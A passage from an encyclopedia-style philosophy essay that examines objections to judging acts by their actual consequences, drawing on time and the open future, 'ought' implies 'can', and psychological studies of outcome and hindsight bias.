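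Singer objected that nobody can verify which act has the best consequences, whereas Boulter objects that most of the consequences do not yet exist when the agent acts. Boulter also directs his objection at every form of consequentialism, because he thinks all consequentialists believe (3).

Boulter thinks that the logician A. N. Prior may have hinted at this problem. In "The Consequences of Actions" (1956), Prior wrote that if other people are free, none of the acts open to a person has any "total consequences", because the future also depends on what others choose. He added that the total is not just impossible to calculate, since "there is no such totality". Prior had once been a determinist, and Hasle and Jakobsen's *Prior's turn from determinism to indeterminism* dates his change of mind to between 1949 and 1953. In a dialogue in 1957, J. L. Mackie asked him to imagine a Mr Smith who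 had correctly predicted all of Prior's decisions. Prior replied that he would then be inclined to stop claiming that he had made any decisions.

Prior's remark is about the moment of choice, so it allows for a total later on. Once everyone else has chosen and events have run their course, the act may have a definite set of consequences. To conclude that this total cannot make the act right because it does not exist yet, one needs something like (5).

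### If the future is as real as the present

The simplest reply is *eternalism*, the view that past, present and future events are equally real. On this view, Friday's cure is as real as Monday's act, just as a distant city is as real as a nearby one, so the cure can make the act right.

Boulter treats this as a way to deny (6), but eternalism does not make the cure occur on Monday. An eternalist would do better to reject (4) and say that a relation requires both things to exist, but not at the same time.

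He thinks eternalism has implications that are too hard to accept. He argues that if it is true, Jill is already performing the act she is still considering, so it is hard to see why she should deliberate. He also thinks it may make everything that happens unavoidable, in which case there are no voluntary acts to call right or wrong.

This seems too quick. Eternalists think that Jill writes the prescription a few minutes after she deliberates, not while she deliberates, and that those later minutes are as real as the present ones. She may write it only because she deliberated, and the fact that she will prescribe B does not mean that she has to. Her freedom may be in doubt if the past and the laws of nature together force her to prescribe B, but that is a worry about determinism, which an eternalist can reject.

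Eternalism has other drawbacks. Orilia (2025), in *Is Presentism Morally More Desirable than Eternalism?*, considers someone tortured in a concentration camp during the Second World War. If eternalism is true, that person's pain is part of reality, just like the pain of someone suffering now in a distant place. Nobody can prevent past pain, so this would not change which drug is best for John. But a consequentialist who adopts eternalism to save her account of rightness has to accept that past pain is real in this way. Eternalism also implies only that the actual future exists, so it does not settle what would have followed from the drugs Jill did not prescribe.

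Fiocco (2013), in *Consequentialism and the World in Time*, argues that consequentialists are committed to a particular view of time, and that this commitment creates two problems. It seems to imply that every act anyone performs is right. It also means that the truth of consequentialism does not depend on the nature of rational beings or of value, which is strange for a theory of morality.

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to consequentialism, thinks Fiocco's arguments are confused. He takes the view of time at issue to be eternalism. By his account, the argument that every act is right depends on the claim that any amount of actual good is better than any amount of merely possible good. If Jill prescribes drug A, John's partial cure is actual and the complete cure he would have got from B is merely possible. On that claim, the partial cure is better, so Jill acts rightly.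 She would also have acted rightly if she had prescribed B, because the complete cure would then have been the actual one.

Chappell replies that calling a state of affairs good means that it is desirable, and that it is generally just as desirable whether or not it comes about. A complete cure is more desirable than a partial one even if John never gets it. This answers the argument, because consequentialists compare outcomes by asking how good each would be if it happened, and the answer stays the same once one of them happens.

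In another of Fiocco's arguments, as Chappell reconstructs it, consequentialism requires eternalism, and eternalism is at most contingently true, meaning that even if it is true, it could have been false. Fiocco concludes that consequentialism is false, because it is not the kind of theory that could be true by luck. Chappell doubts that eternalism is contingent, but his main objection is that consequentialism does not require it.

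### The winning ticket

Suppose a woman buys a lottery ticket on Friday and its number is drawn on Saturday. She bought the winning ticket on Friday, but it was the winning ticket because of Saturday's draw, which did not physically change it. Perhaps a later event can make an act right in the same way. The relation between Jill's act and John's recovery need not hold on Monday or on Friday, just as the Battle of Hastings came before Magna Carta but there is no particular date on which it did so.

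Chappell defends the view that whether an act is right can depend on later events. If someone says on Monday that she will wake up tomorrow, whether her statement is true depends on what happens on Tuesday. He sees nothing mysterious in later events "changing the past" in this sense, because they do not rearrange past matter. He adds that having certain consequences is an ordinary property of acts, which people who reject consequentialism should also recognise. Any puzzle about how an act can have that property before the consequences occur is therefore not a puzzle about rightness.

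Boulter's principle would rule out many ordinary moral judgments. If a poisoner puts arsenic in the sugar on Monday and her victim dies on Wednesday, most people would say that her act was wrong at least partly because it killed him, although on Monday nobody had died. The same problem affects theories of rights. Griffith (2018), in *Intergenerational Rights and the Problem of Cross-Temporal Relations*, argues that it is difficult to attribute rights to future people if the future does not exist.

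Boulter accepts that a person can be related to dead ancestors through a chain of generations, because every link in the chain once existed. But he denies that descendants who have never existed can make him a great-great-great-grandfather now. He expects most people to agree that something that has never existed cannot make a difference to the properties of something that exists.

That is surely true if "make a difference" means "cause a change", but nobody thinks that the draw changes the ticket retroactively. The harder question is what makes it true on Friday that the ticket will win. An eternalist can answer that the draw does, but a *presentist*, who believes that only present things exist, cannot. She presumably believes that Caesar crossed the Rubicon, so she already needs an account of truths about the past, but that account may not work for a future that nothing has yet settled.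 Anyone who gives the ticket reply and rejects eternalism therefore has to find something else to make truths about the future true.

### Rightness that arrives later

One could also reject (5) and say that an act becomes right as its consequences occur. Boulter thinks this would require things that no longer exist to change. He considers whether a past act could become right through a "Cambridge change", which is a change in what is true of a thing without any change in the thing itself. For example, Queen Anne's death recedes further into the past every year.

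Even if it can, Boulter argues, the results are awkward. A dam might do 20 units of harm while the builders are clearing the valley, then 200 units of good over fifty years, and then burst and do 500 units of harm. Compared with leaving the valley alone, the running total is −20, then +180, then −320. So building the dam was wrong, then right, then wrong again, and both changes came after the builders had finished. Boulter imagines somebody defending a war by saying that it is wrong now but will be right in a couple of years.

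A consequentialist can avoid this by counting only the final total and treating the earlier figures as evidence of it. But if she also holds that an act becomes right or wrong only when the total is complete, building the dam is neither right nor wrong for centuries. Boulter objects that the verdict would come far too late for the agent to have any reason to care about it.

According to Chappell, Fiocco argues that if the future is unsettled, no act ever has a settled status, because some overwhelmingly good or bad effect could still occur. Chappell replies that two possible histories might eventually become the same again, or at least stop differing in value, for example once the universe is too cold for life. If life goes on forever and the effects never settle, he thinks we should accept that the act's objective rightness is never settled either.

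That is consistent, but it leaves rightness with remarkably little role in people's lives. Moore could say that praise and blame do not have to wait until an act is right or wrong. People would then deliberate, advise, blame and forgive each other, and die before any of their acts became either.

### No verdict at the moment of choice

The ticket reply works only if it can be true today that an undetermined event will happen tomorrow. Aristotle doubted this. He reasoned that if it is true today that there will be a sea battle tomorrow, nobody can prevent the battle, and if it is false, the battle is impossible. Since the battle may or may not happen, he concluded that the prediction is neither true nor false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* describes a modern version of this view, called supervaluationism. On this view, a prediction is true now if it comes true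 in every possible future, false now if it comes true in none, and otherwise neither.

Other philosophers who believe in an open future disagree. In *The Open Future* (2021), Patrick Todd argues that "there will be a battle" and "there will be no battle" are both false. According to *On the idea that all future tensed contingents are false*, which rejects his argument, Todd reasons that only the present and the laws of nature could make a prediction true, and that they leave both outcomes possible. MacFarlane, commenting on Todd's book, lists another view, that one of the predictions is true but it is indeterminate which.

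To see how this affects the actual-consequence standard, suppose a harbour-master must decide today whether to send out the grain ships. If the two fleets fight tomorrow, the ships will sink, which would be 100 units worse than keeping them in port. If the fleets do not fight, the city will get its grain, which would be 20 units better. Nothing yet determines whether the admirals will fight, and sending the grain ships will not influence them.

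| View of the open future | "Sending the ships will turn out better" | "Keeping them in port will turn out better" |
|---|---|---|
| One prediction is true, but it is indeterminate which | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
| Supervaluationism | Neither true nor false | Neither true nor false |
| Todd's view | False | False |

On either of the views in the first two rows, the standard does not determine today which act is right. On Todd's view it appears to, but every gamble on an undetermined event would then count as right until it failed. If an act is right whenever no alternative will turn out better, then sending the ships and keeping them in port are both right today. But if the fleets fight tomorrow, it will then be true that sending the ships was wrong.

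A defender of the actual-consequence standard can reject Aristotle's first step. The fact that there *will* be a battle does not mean that there *must* be one. So the prediction may already be true, and one act may already be right, although nobody can know which. She then has to explain what makes the prediction true, and eternalism is the most obvious answer.

The harbour-master's position would be common. If chance affects who is born, nearly every act has undetermined effects large enough to change whether it is better or worse than its alternatives. If the future is open, then, hardly any act would be right or wrong when the agent performed it.

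### Probabilities that already exist

Under the prospective standard, we can judge the harbour-master's choice before knowing whether there will be a battle. If the chance of a battle is 1 in 10, the expected value of sending the ships is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 100 = 8, compared with 0 for keeping them in port, so he ought to send them. If the chance were greater than 1 in 6, he ought to keep them in port.

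The statement that there is a 1 in 10 chance of a battle tomorrow can be true today even if no prediction of the battle is yet true. It is in a sense about tomorrow, but Cohen and Timmerman point out in *Probabilism* that such a statement, if true, follows from the laws of nature together with the present and the past. If the standard is evidence-relative, the probabilities depend on evidence that the harbour-master has today. Chappell makes this point against Fiocco, whose arguments he thinks fail from the outset against consequentialists who judge acts by expected value.

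Cohen and Timmerman apply the idea to an agent's own future choices. Stella, a doctor, can cure Bob by giving him two injections. The first by itself would harm him, and with no injections he would stay ill. Philosophers disagree about whether she should give the first if she would freely fail to give the second. Some say no, because Bob would end up worse off, while others say yes, because giving both injections is the best thing she can do. Cohen and Timmerman think that free choices require an open future, so there is no truth about what Stella would freely do next, only a probability, *p*, that she would give the second injection.

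What she ought to do then depends on *p* and on what is at stake, as it seems it should. In one version, the first injection by itself would kill Bob. If curing him is 10 better than leaving him ill, and killing him is 1,000 worse than leaving him ill, then giving the first injection has better prospects only if *p* is above about 99 per cent. In another version, Bob will die tomorrow without treatment, and the first injection by itself would kill him today. If curing him is 1,000 better than doing nothing, and his dying a day early is 1 worse than doing nothing, then *p* only has to be above about 0.1 per cent.

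Boulter does not think this saves consequentialism. He calls such theories "quasi-consequentialism", because they no longer say that consequences make acts right. Expected consequences, like actual ones, do not exist when the agent acts. The agent's expectations do exist then, but they are states of mind that come before the act, so they are not consequences of it. The content of an expectation is not a consequence either, he argues, just as the content of a thought about giraffes is not a giraffe.

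A chance-relative standard faces a similar objection. Boulter considers the proposal that an act is right because of its power or tendency to produce good results. This power exists when the act is performed, but he thinks it belongs to the act or the agent and is not a further thing that the act brings about. The same objection applies to judging an act by the results of past acts of its kind. Those results are a guide only if some feature of that kind of act reliably produces them, and then that feature is what makes the act right, even when the good results fail to appear.

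He is right that prospectivists must give up (3) if it means that only what actually happens later can make an act right. But they can say that they never accepted (3) in that sense, and that they have always used "consequentialism" to mean judging acts by the value of their possible results.

Boulter expects that reply, and says that such a theory hardly differs from traditional natural law theory, which bases ethics on what human beings need to flourish. He sketches a version in which an agent's reasons are *possible* goods to pursue and possible evils to avoid, so he too thinks that outcomes that may never happen can bear on what someone ought to do. Unlike the prospective standard, though, his theory counts an act as right only if it is the kind of act that tends to promote human goods, it suits the circumstances, and the agent's main intention is to bring those goods about. A doctor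 who hated John and prescribed drug A only in the hope that it would fail would therefore act wrongly. By the prospective standard she would act rightly, because the drug's prospects do not depend on why she chose it.

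## Whether anyone can choose the act that would turn out best

If the future is as real as the present, there may already be a fact about which of Jill's three drugs would turn out best for John, but it does not follow that she can choose that drug. Many philosophers accept that "ought" implies "can", which means that a person has an obligation to do something only if she can do it. Someone who cannot swim, for example, has no obligation to swim out to a drowning child. Several philosophers have argued that the actual-consequence standard requires more than people can do, although it seems to respect this principle because it compares only the acts available to the agent.

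### Beating the champion

In *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism*, Howard-Snyder (1997) imagines that she, an ordinary chess player, has to play the world champion Anatoly Karpov. Something important, such as another person's career, depends on her winning. She tries to win and fails. She was physically able to make many series of moves, at least one of which would have beaten him. But it seems plain that she could not have beaten Karpov, and it would be unfair to blame her for losing.

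She thinks that producing the best consequences is like this, only harder. Working out which of your acts would have the best results until the end of time is a more complicated problem than working out how to beat Karpov. One can put her argument in four steps:

1. By the actual-consequence standard, you always ought to produce the best consequences.
2. Often you cannot produce the best consequences, because you do not know which act would do so.
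3. "Ought" implies "can".
4. So it is often false that you ought to produce the best consequences, and the standard is false.

Singer and Jackson objected that people cannot use the actual-consequence standard. Howard-Snyder allows her opponents to say that a moral theory need not guide anyone, so Bales's distinction between a criterion and a decision procedure does not answer her objection.

Step 2 depends on what "can" means. Howard-Snyder connects it with responsibility, holding that people are responsible only for what is up to them, and that winning a game is up to you only if choosing to win makes it very likely that you will. Pete Sampras could serve an ace against most tennis players, even though he sometimes missed when he tried. An ordinary chess player who tries to beat Karpov will almost certainly lose, so winning is not up to that player.

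But suppose she wins by a fluke. The philosopher J. L. Austin thought that if a golfer sinks a difficult putt, it follows that he was able to. Howard-Snyder disagrees, but she says that conceding the point would barely weaken her argument. The standard would then have only about a one in a billion chance of being true, since that is roughly how likely anyone is to guess the best acts over the long run.

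### Two senses of "can"

Carlson (1999), in *The Oughts and Cans of Objective Consequentialism*, replies with a different example. You are standing in front of a safe and don't know that its combination is 448-961-5237. You can dial any ten-digit number, so you can dial this one. The example is clearer than the chess match because someone set the combination in advance, whereas the moves that would have won depend on how Karpov would have answered each one.

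Carlson first objects that perhaps you *can* open the safe. Dialling 448-961-5237 would open it, and you would succeed if you tried to dial that number. Ability may require only that you would succeed if you tried to do the act under some description. Howard-Snyder instead requires that you would probably succeed if you tried to do it under the description in question, such as "opening the safe" or "producing the best consequences".

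| Task | Can the agent make the movements? | Chance of success if she aims at the result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the safe | Yes | 1 in 10 billion |
| Beat Karpov | Yes | Close to 0 |
| Give John the drug that will cure him | Yes | 1 in 2 |
| Give John the drug with the best prospects | Yes | Close to 1 |

Andrić (2016) sides with Howard-Snyder on this point. He borrows the philosopher Eric Wiland's example of an article that explains how to cure AIDS. You are able to type every letter of such an article in the right order. If that meant you could write the article, common-sense morality would surely require you to do so. Common-sense morality does not require this, so you cannot write the article. Andrić thinks that any theory of ability on which you could write it gives people too many abilities.

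Some philosophers would explain the inability by the nature of know-how. According to intellectualism, which Jason Stanley defends, knowing how to do something is knowing that some particular method is a way to do it. You do not know that dialling 448-961-5237 is a way to open the safe, so on this view you do not know how to open it. But the view is controversial, and Andrić does not rely on it.

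Howard-Snyder admits that in one sense she could have beaten Karpov, but she denies that this is the sense that matters for obligation. Which sense matters seems to depend on why one accepts the principle that "ought" implies "can". If the reason is that it would be unfair to blame people for failing at what they could not manage, then being able to make the right movements is not enough. But Moore thought that an act can be wrong without deserving blame, so he would not accept the principle for that reason. Vranas (2007), in *I Ought, Therefore I Can*, argues for the principle from three premises that do not involve blame: obligations correspond to reasons for action, reasons to potential actions, and potential actions to ability plus opportunity.

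Another difficulty is how much success Howard-Snyder's account of ability requires. Andrew Cortens pointed out that people sometimes cannot discover which moral theory is true. By her reasoning, they would then be unable to do what they ought to do, and it would be false that they ought to do it. Howard-Snyder replies that such cases are rare, and that an earnest attempt to do the right thing nearly always makes doing it more probable. Here she counts someone as able to do a thing if trying would *significantly increase* the likelihood of doing it, a weaker requirement than making it very likely.

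By the weaker requirement, Jill may be able to give John the cure. If she picked blindly from the three drugs, she would have a one in three chance, but if she aims at a complete cure, she will choose between B and C and have a one in two chance. Howard-Snyder could answer that trying hardly improves anyone's chance of producing the best total consequences, which is plausible if unforeseeable effects are as large as Lenman thinks. The chess match would then be an imperfect analogy, because trying to win at chess does help a little.

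### What the standard requires of the player

Carlson's second objection accepts, for the sake of argument, that you cannot open the safe. He distinguishes a type of act, such as opening a door, from a property that a particular act may have. Producing the best consequences may be a type of act you cannot perform, but you can dial 448-961-5237, and that act has the property of producing the best consequences. It is therefore what you ought to do, and the standard requires nothing impossible.

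Howard-Snyder considered this defence in her original article. If the standard requires an agent to perform whichever of her possible acts would have the best consequences, she cannot obey it, for the same reason that she cannot beat Karpov. If it requires her only to make certain moves, it becomes a long list of unconnected instructions, such as that one person ought to move a pawn, another check her email, and a third take two steps to the left. Howard-Snyder defended her argument again in *Response to Carlson and Qizilbash* (1999).

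Andrić thinks Carlson's distinction is not enough, because Carlson does not make clear which of these two instructions he means. Carlson should have chosen the second. The player's only obligation is to make the winning moves. The general statement that an act is obligatory if and only if it has better consequences than any alternative explains what the acts on the list have in common. It is not a further instruction that she has to obey.

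Similarly, the right answer to 17 × 23 on a school test is 391. A pupil who cannot multiply can still write "391", but she cannot deliberately give the right answer. That does not make 391 wrong or the teacher's marking arbitrary.

A critic might object that you ought to do what you ought to do, and that the chess player cannot do this because she does not know what it is. Andrić replies that the first claim has two meanings. It could mean only that if you ought to perform an act, you ought to perform that act, which is trivial. It could also mean that you ought to perform the act *as* the one you ought to perform. This is not trivial, and consequentialists have often said that people should act from other motives.

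Andrić's replies defeat the four-step argument, but the repaired standard still has strange implications. It implies that if typing the article on AIDS would have the best consequences, you ought to type those particular letters in that order, even though you have no obligation to write the article. In his later book, *From Value to Rightness*, Andrić uses examples with this structure to argue against the actual-consequence standard. The principle that "ought" implies "can" explains why you have no obligation to write the article, and Andrić argues that the considerations behind the principle also explain why you have no obligation to type the letters. These considerations are intuitive plausibility, the need for moral theories to guide action, fairness in blaming people, and the nature of moral reasons. Defenders of the standard can use Bales's and Moore's replies about guidance and blame,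 but they have less to say about why anyone should have a reason to type a string of letters that looks no better to her than any other.

Non-consequentialists can face the same problem. Suppose you open a door and hit someone you had no way of knowing was there. A theory that forbids whatever in fact violates a person's rights implies that you should not have opened the door.

### When every choice would be wrong

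Howard-Snyder's chess player could have complied with the standard by luck, but Gustafsson (2019), in *Is Objective Act Consequentialism Satisfiable?*, describes someone who could not comply even that way. He starts from the Principle of Satisfiability: whenever a person has a finite number of possible acts, at least one of them would not be wrong if she performed it. The principle is limited to finite numbers because, with infinitely many options, every option can be worse than some other, as when someone may choose any number of happy days but has to name a number.

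Gustafsson's proof that the actual-consequence standard violates this principle relies on several assumptions:

- People can sometimes act otherwise than they in fact do.
- If you had acted otherwise, something before your choice would have been different, such as a historical fact, a law of nature or your own desires.
- The outcome of an act is what would happen if you performed it, and for each possible act there is a single closest possible world in which you perform it.
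- Which acts you can perform does not depend on which one you do perform.

The first two follow from soft determinism, the view that determinism is true but people can sometimes act otherwise.

Suppose you are choosing between becoming an investment banker and a voluntary worker. You cannot settle now what you will do with your money later. You will in fact become a banker, because you are selfish, and you will do little good with your money. You would do more good as a voluntary worker, so becoming a banker is wrong.

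By the second assumption, if you had chosen voluntary work, something about the situation would already have been different before you chose. In this case, your motives would have been less selfish. But if you had had those motives and become a banker instead, you would have given away a fortune and done more good than any voluntary worker could. So choosing voluntary work would have been wrong too.

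| Situation | What you do | Value of its outcome | Value of the alternative, judged from that situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things are | Become a banker | 1 | 2 |
| If you had chosen otherwise | Become a voluntary worker | 2 | 3 |

As things are, voluntary work is the right choice, because its outcome is worth 2 and banking's is worth 1. But it would not have been right if you had chosen it. These are your only two options, so you would have acted wrongly whichever you chose.

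One might try to avoid the problem by dividing the acts more finely, so that becoming a selfish banker and becoming an altruistic banker are different acts. But as things are, only the first is open to you, and it is wrong. One might also restrict the principle so that it concerns only whether some act would be right if you performed it *in the situation you are actually in*. Gustafsson replies that this would not help you to comply, because if you had chosen voluntary work, you would have been in a different situation, where that choice would have been wrong.

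Rejecting the assumption of a single closest world does not help much either. Gustafsson says one could restate the case using the probabilities of different results.

A defender would most naturally drop the second assumption. Someone who believes free choices are undetermined can say that you could have chosen voluntary work with exactly the same past and the same selfish character. Banking would then still have been worth 1, and voluntary work would have been right. A determinist can say something similar by supposing that a tiny violation of the laws of nature would have changed your choice and nothing before it.

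Gustafsson objects that you would then be choosing voluntary work while your own beliefs and desires favoured banking, which makes no psychological sense. The objection is weaker than it looks, because people sometimes act against their settled desires. A passing pang of sympathy might make a selfish person volunteer without making him give away a banker's fortune ten years later. But Gustafsson needs only one possible case in which the smallest change that would alter the choice is a lasting one. To rule out every such case, a determinist has to judge some options by imagining that people choose them for no reason of their own.

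A defender could also reject the Principle of Satisfiability. Gustafsson supports the principle by saying that nobody can be guided by a theory she cannot comply with, but many defenders of the actual-consequence standard have already given up the idea that the standard should guide people. Still, it is hard to accept that someone with a perfectly good option would have done wrong by taking it.

### Too clumsy to do what is best

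If you don't know a combination, someone can tell you the number. Religious believers may think they have an adviser who knows the consequences of every act. In a 1999 response, Howard-Snyder points out that even a consequentialist God would have to allow for human disobedience and error when issuing commands, so obeying those commands might not produce the best consequences.

Hájek argues that even perfect information would not be enough for you to choose the act that would turn out best. Suppose God tells you that the run of new Buddhas and Einsteins will follow only if you enter the pub 17 milliseconds after a certain second. You still cannot choose to do that, because nobody can time their steps that precisely. If you can aim only at the right second, and are equally likely to arrive at any point within it, your chance of arriving in the right millisecond is about one in a thousand. If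 your hand movements during each of the next two seconds must be equally exact, your chance falls to one in a billion.

Hájek presents this clumsiness as a dilemma about describing a person's options. People can choose among coarse options, such as "go to the pub", but no single history would follow from each. It is more plausible that a single history would follow from an option specified to the millisecond, but people cannot choose among options that precise. Moore himself counted an act as an alternative only if it was within the agent's voluntary control.

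Every description in between has at least one of these problems, and some have both. You may be able to choose the second in which you arrive but not the tenth of a second. Yet even a tenth of a second contains a hundred milliseconds, and arriving at different ones could lead to very different histories.

A defender could say that the option is to *try* to arrive at 17 milliseconds past. People can choose to try, but trying could lead to any of a thousand arrival times, so this brings back the problem with coarse options. Someone who believes in counterfacts can answer that there is a fact about which of these times it would have been, but she then has to defend such facts against Hájek's argument that nothing makes them true.

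### Choosing the best prospect

The prospective standard avoids clumsiness because a coarse option's prospects already include the different ways it might go. As with the stranger's shopping, the very good and very bad futures that might follow a trip to the pub cancel out in the average, so you can decide whether to go by asking whether you would enjoy it.

The prospective standard does not completely avoid Howard-Snyder's argument. Jill can deliberately give John the drug with the best prospects, because she knows that it is A. But Howard-Snyder observes that finding the best act is at least as hard when rightness depends on objective chances as when it depends on actual results. On an evidence-relative version, the hurried doctor Harry had evidence that settled which treatment had the best prospects, but he had no time to work out which it was, so he might well have failed if he had tried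 to choose it. A prospectivist can borrow Andrić's reply and say that Harry was able to prescribe the treatment that in fact had the best prospects, but Moore can use the same reply.

Howard-Snyder accepts that her argument may also cause trouble for subjective consequentialism, if nobody has good reason to believe that any particular act has the best consequences. She does not think this defends objective consequentialism, since there are other moral theories to choose from. Qizilbash (1999), in *The Rejection of Objective Consequentialism: A Comment*, thinks she gives too little weight to the reply that the standard applies only to acts people can perform. But he argues that other considerations about "ought" and "can" count against both kinds of consequentialism, even when their defenders limit them to such acts.

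Gustafsson's problem can also arise for the prospective standard. It applies to a standard based on objective chances if one can restate his case with probabilities, and it can also apply to a standard based on evidence. Suppose you know how selfish you are, so that on your evidence banking has an expected value of 1 and voluntary work 2. If you had chosen voluntary work, you would have been more altruistic and might have known it. On that evidence, banking would have had an expected value of 3, so voluntary work would have been wrong.

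The prospective standard avoids this problem if your evidence would have been the same whichever career you chose. Each career's prospects would then also have been the same whichever you chose, so the career with the better prospects would have been right if you had chosen it. A prospectivist therefore has to worry only about cases where a different choice would have meant different evidence, whereas a defender of the actual-consequence standard has to worry about any difference in the facts that affects the outcome, knowable or not.

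A person's evidence also depends on what she decides to investigate. Christopher Jay objects that, on one version of subjective consequentialism, whether an act is permissible can depend on an arbitrary choice about which of its possible results to investigate. Forschler (2022), in *Reply to Jay on Subjective Consequentialism and Deontic Variance*, argues that this variation is harmless. The variation at least leaves people able to comply with the theory, because someone who has stopped investigating can still choose the act with the best prospects given what she has found.

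## What a known outcome shows about the decision behind it

People usually judge each other's choices after seeing the results. A hospital board meets to review an operation because the patient died, and seldom reviews one that went well. Under the actual-consequence standard, the death bears directly on whether the surgeon was right to operate. Under the prospective standard it does not, because it cannot change the prospects at the time she chose. But the board was not there then, and the death may be evidence that she overlooked something.

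Psychologists distinguish two ways a board reviewing a surgeon's decision can give too much weight to the patient's death. *Hindsight bias* is thinking, once one knows what happened, that it was easier to foresee than it would have seemed beforehand. It leads the board to overestimate how likely the death was. *Outcome bias* is rating the same decision, made on the same information, as better or worse because of its result. A board with this bias may know exactly how likely the death was and still think less of the surgeon because the patient died.

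### The same decision with a different result

In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) looked for outcome bias in cases where hindsight bias could not explain it. They gave 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania 15 descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man has a painful heart condition that has forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. Each student read one version in which the operation succeeds and, at a different point in the series, another in which the man dies. The students rated the thinking behind each decision from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable).

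Across all the matched pairs, the students rated a decision 0.70 points higher on average when it succeeded. The effect might have been larger if each student had seen only one version of each decision, because many said they remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether they ought to take results into account. Seven said no and one was unsure, but those seven had also rated successful decisions higher. So had all four students who believed they had ignored the results.

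A student might still have suspected that the physician knew more than the description included. To rule this out, Baron and Hershey gave 40 other students a series of gambles that depended on a fair roulette wheel. In one, a man can take $200 or an 80 per cent chance of $300, which has an expected value of $240. He learns the gamble's outcome whichever option he chooses. The students gave ratings on a scale from 30 to −30.

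| Decision | Scale | Rating after the better news | Rating after the worse news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physician chooses heart surgery | 3 to −3 | 0.85 | −0.05 |
| Patient chooses heart surgery | 3 to −3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Man gambles on $300 | 30 to −30 | 7.5 | −6.5 |
| Man takes the sure $200 | 30 to −30 | 15.1 | 9.3 |

In the last row, the man gets $200 whether he would have won or lost the gamble he declined. The students judged his caution more favorably when he would have lost.

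In another experiment, the loser had chosen better than the winner. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students to imagine that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each of the two would get $20 if the classmate drew a red card. An ordinary deck was half red, and a mystery deck had an unknown proportion of red cards. The classmate drew a card from the mystery deck, put it back, and switched to the ordinary deck for the next draw. The card from the mystery deck was red in one version and black in another.

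Suppose every proportion of red cards in the mystery deck was equally likely at first. Drawing one red card then raises the chance that the next will be red from 1/2 to 2/3, and drawing a black one lowers it to 1/3. So the winner exchanged a 2/3 chance for a 1/2 chance, while the loser exchanged a 1/3 chance for a 1/2 chance. Yet of the 29 students who read about the winner, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 who read about the loser, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

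Baron and Hershey suggest that people learn a generally useful rule, that bad results come from bad decisions, and apply it where it does not hold. A death may also draw attention to the arguments against operating. They found signs of this shift in attention in some cases but not others, so it cannot be the whole explanation. Some students seemed to regard luck as a skill. One wrote that a good outcome shows the physician "has good luck with his decisions".

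Aiyer, Kam and colleagues published their plan in advance, then repeated the heart-surgery case with 692 people online (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). Each person read only one version. On average, they rated the physician's decision 1.81 if the operation succeeded and 0.45 if it failed. That difference is 1.10 times the typical spread of individual answers, a measure psychologists call Cohen's *d*. When the patient made the decision, *d* was 0.77. Both effects are large by the usual standards of psychology.

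Participants in the replication, however, disagreed with the original ones about whether results should count. Most said they should. Only 44 said they should not, and those 44 also gave lower ratings after a failure. Some participants may have thought the question was about possible outcomes, which a surgeon certainly ought to consider before she operates. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, 29 of 33 students said results should not count in rating a decision, though those 29 also rated successes higher. The replication makes it doubtful that most people think results should not count, at least when they have read about only one result.

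### Thinking that one knew it all along

Baron and Hershey told people the probabilities, but a hospital board often has to estimate them when it already knows what happened. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, examined how this knowledge affects people's estimates. His participants read accounts of events they knew little about. An online essay, *Hindsight bias*, describes one such account, of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The possible endings were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement, and a stalemate without one. Fischhoff told each of four groups that a different ending had happened, and told a fifth group nothing about the result. All five groups estimated how probable each ending had been.

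In his first experiment, Fischhoff found that people gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they had heard about, whether or not the report was true. They also changed their minds about which details in the account were relevant. In the second, he asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome, and they overestimated what they would have known. In the third, they overestimated what other people who did not know the outcome had known. Most were unaware that the outcome had influenced them.

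In a later experiment, reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, participants put the probability of the actual outcome at 61 per cent on average when asked to judge in hindsight, and at 50 per cent when asked to judge as if in foresight. Christensen-Szalanski and Willham (1991) combined 122 studies in *The hindsight bias* and found a small effect overall, with a correlation of 0.17 between knowing the result and giving it a higher probability.

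Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated his second experiment with 890 people and found a clear effect (*d* = 0.60). Seda and colleagues (2025), in the preprint *Hindsight Bias*, repeated it with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference between judgments made with and without knowledge of the result. The pooled effect across all their comparisons was *d* = 0.12.

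FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an online list of replications, includes another failed replication, from 2024. But that study may describe the same data as the Brazilian one, since both dealt with depressive symptoms and reported their main result in almost the same words. There is good evidence that hindsight bias exists, but its strength in experiments like Fischhoff's is uncertain.

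### Two careless drivers

Kneer and Machery (2019), in *No luck for moral luck*, describe two people, Sally and John, who drive home equally drunk. A child stumbles in front of Sally's car and dies. John arrives home without incident. Is Sally more to blame than John?

The question comes from two 1976 papers called "Moral Luck", one by Bernard Williams and one by Thomas Nagel. Many philosophers have thought that people are inclined to say yes. But most people also accept the *control principle*, that we are morally responsible only for what is under our control, and neither Sally nor John controlled whether a child was in the road.

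One response is to keep the judgment that Sally is more to blame and give up the control principle. Nagel showed why the principle is hard to apply consistently. If we ignore luck in results, it seems we should also ignore luck in circumstances. A man who committed atrocities under the Nazis might have lived harmlessly if he had emigrated before Hitler came to power. Temperament also depends on luck. If we set aside everything luck affects, there may be nothing left to blame anyone for. Nagel did not claim to have solved the problem.

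Williams thought that results could affect even whether a choice was justified. He imagined a painter, based loosely on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in Tahiti and cannot know in advance whether he will succeed. Williams held that only success could justify him, though not every failure would show that he had chosen wrongly. If he were injured on the way, for example, he would never find out whether he could have become a great artist.

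Another response is that the child's death changes only what we know about how careless the driver was. In real life nobody can compare exactly how careless two drivers were, but a driver who hits someone is more likely to have been speeding or looking at the radio. This explains why we tend to blame drivers like Sally more. It also implies that once we know Sally and John were equally careless, we should blame them equally.

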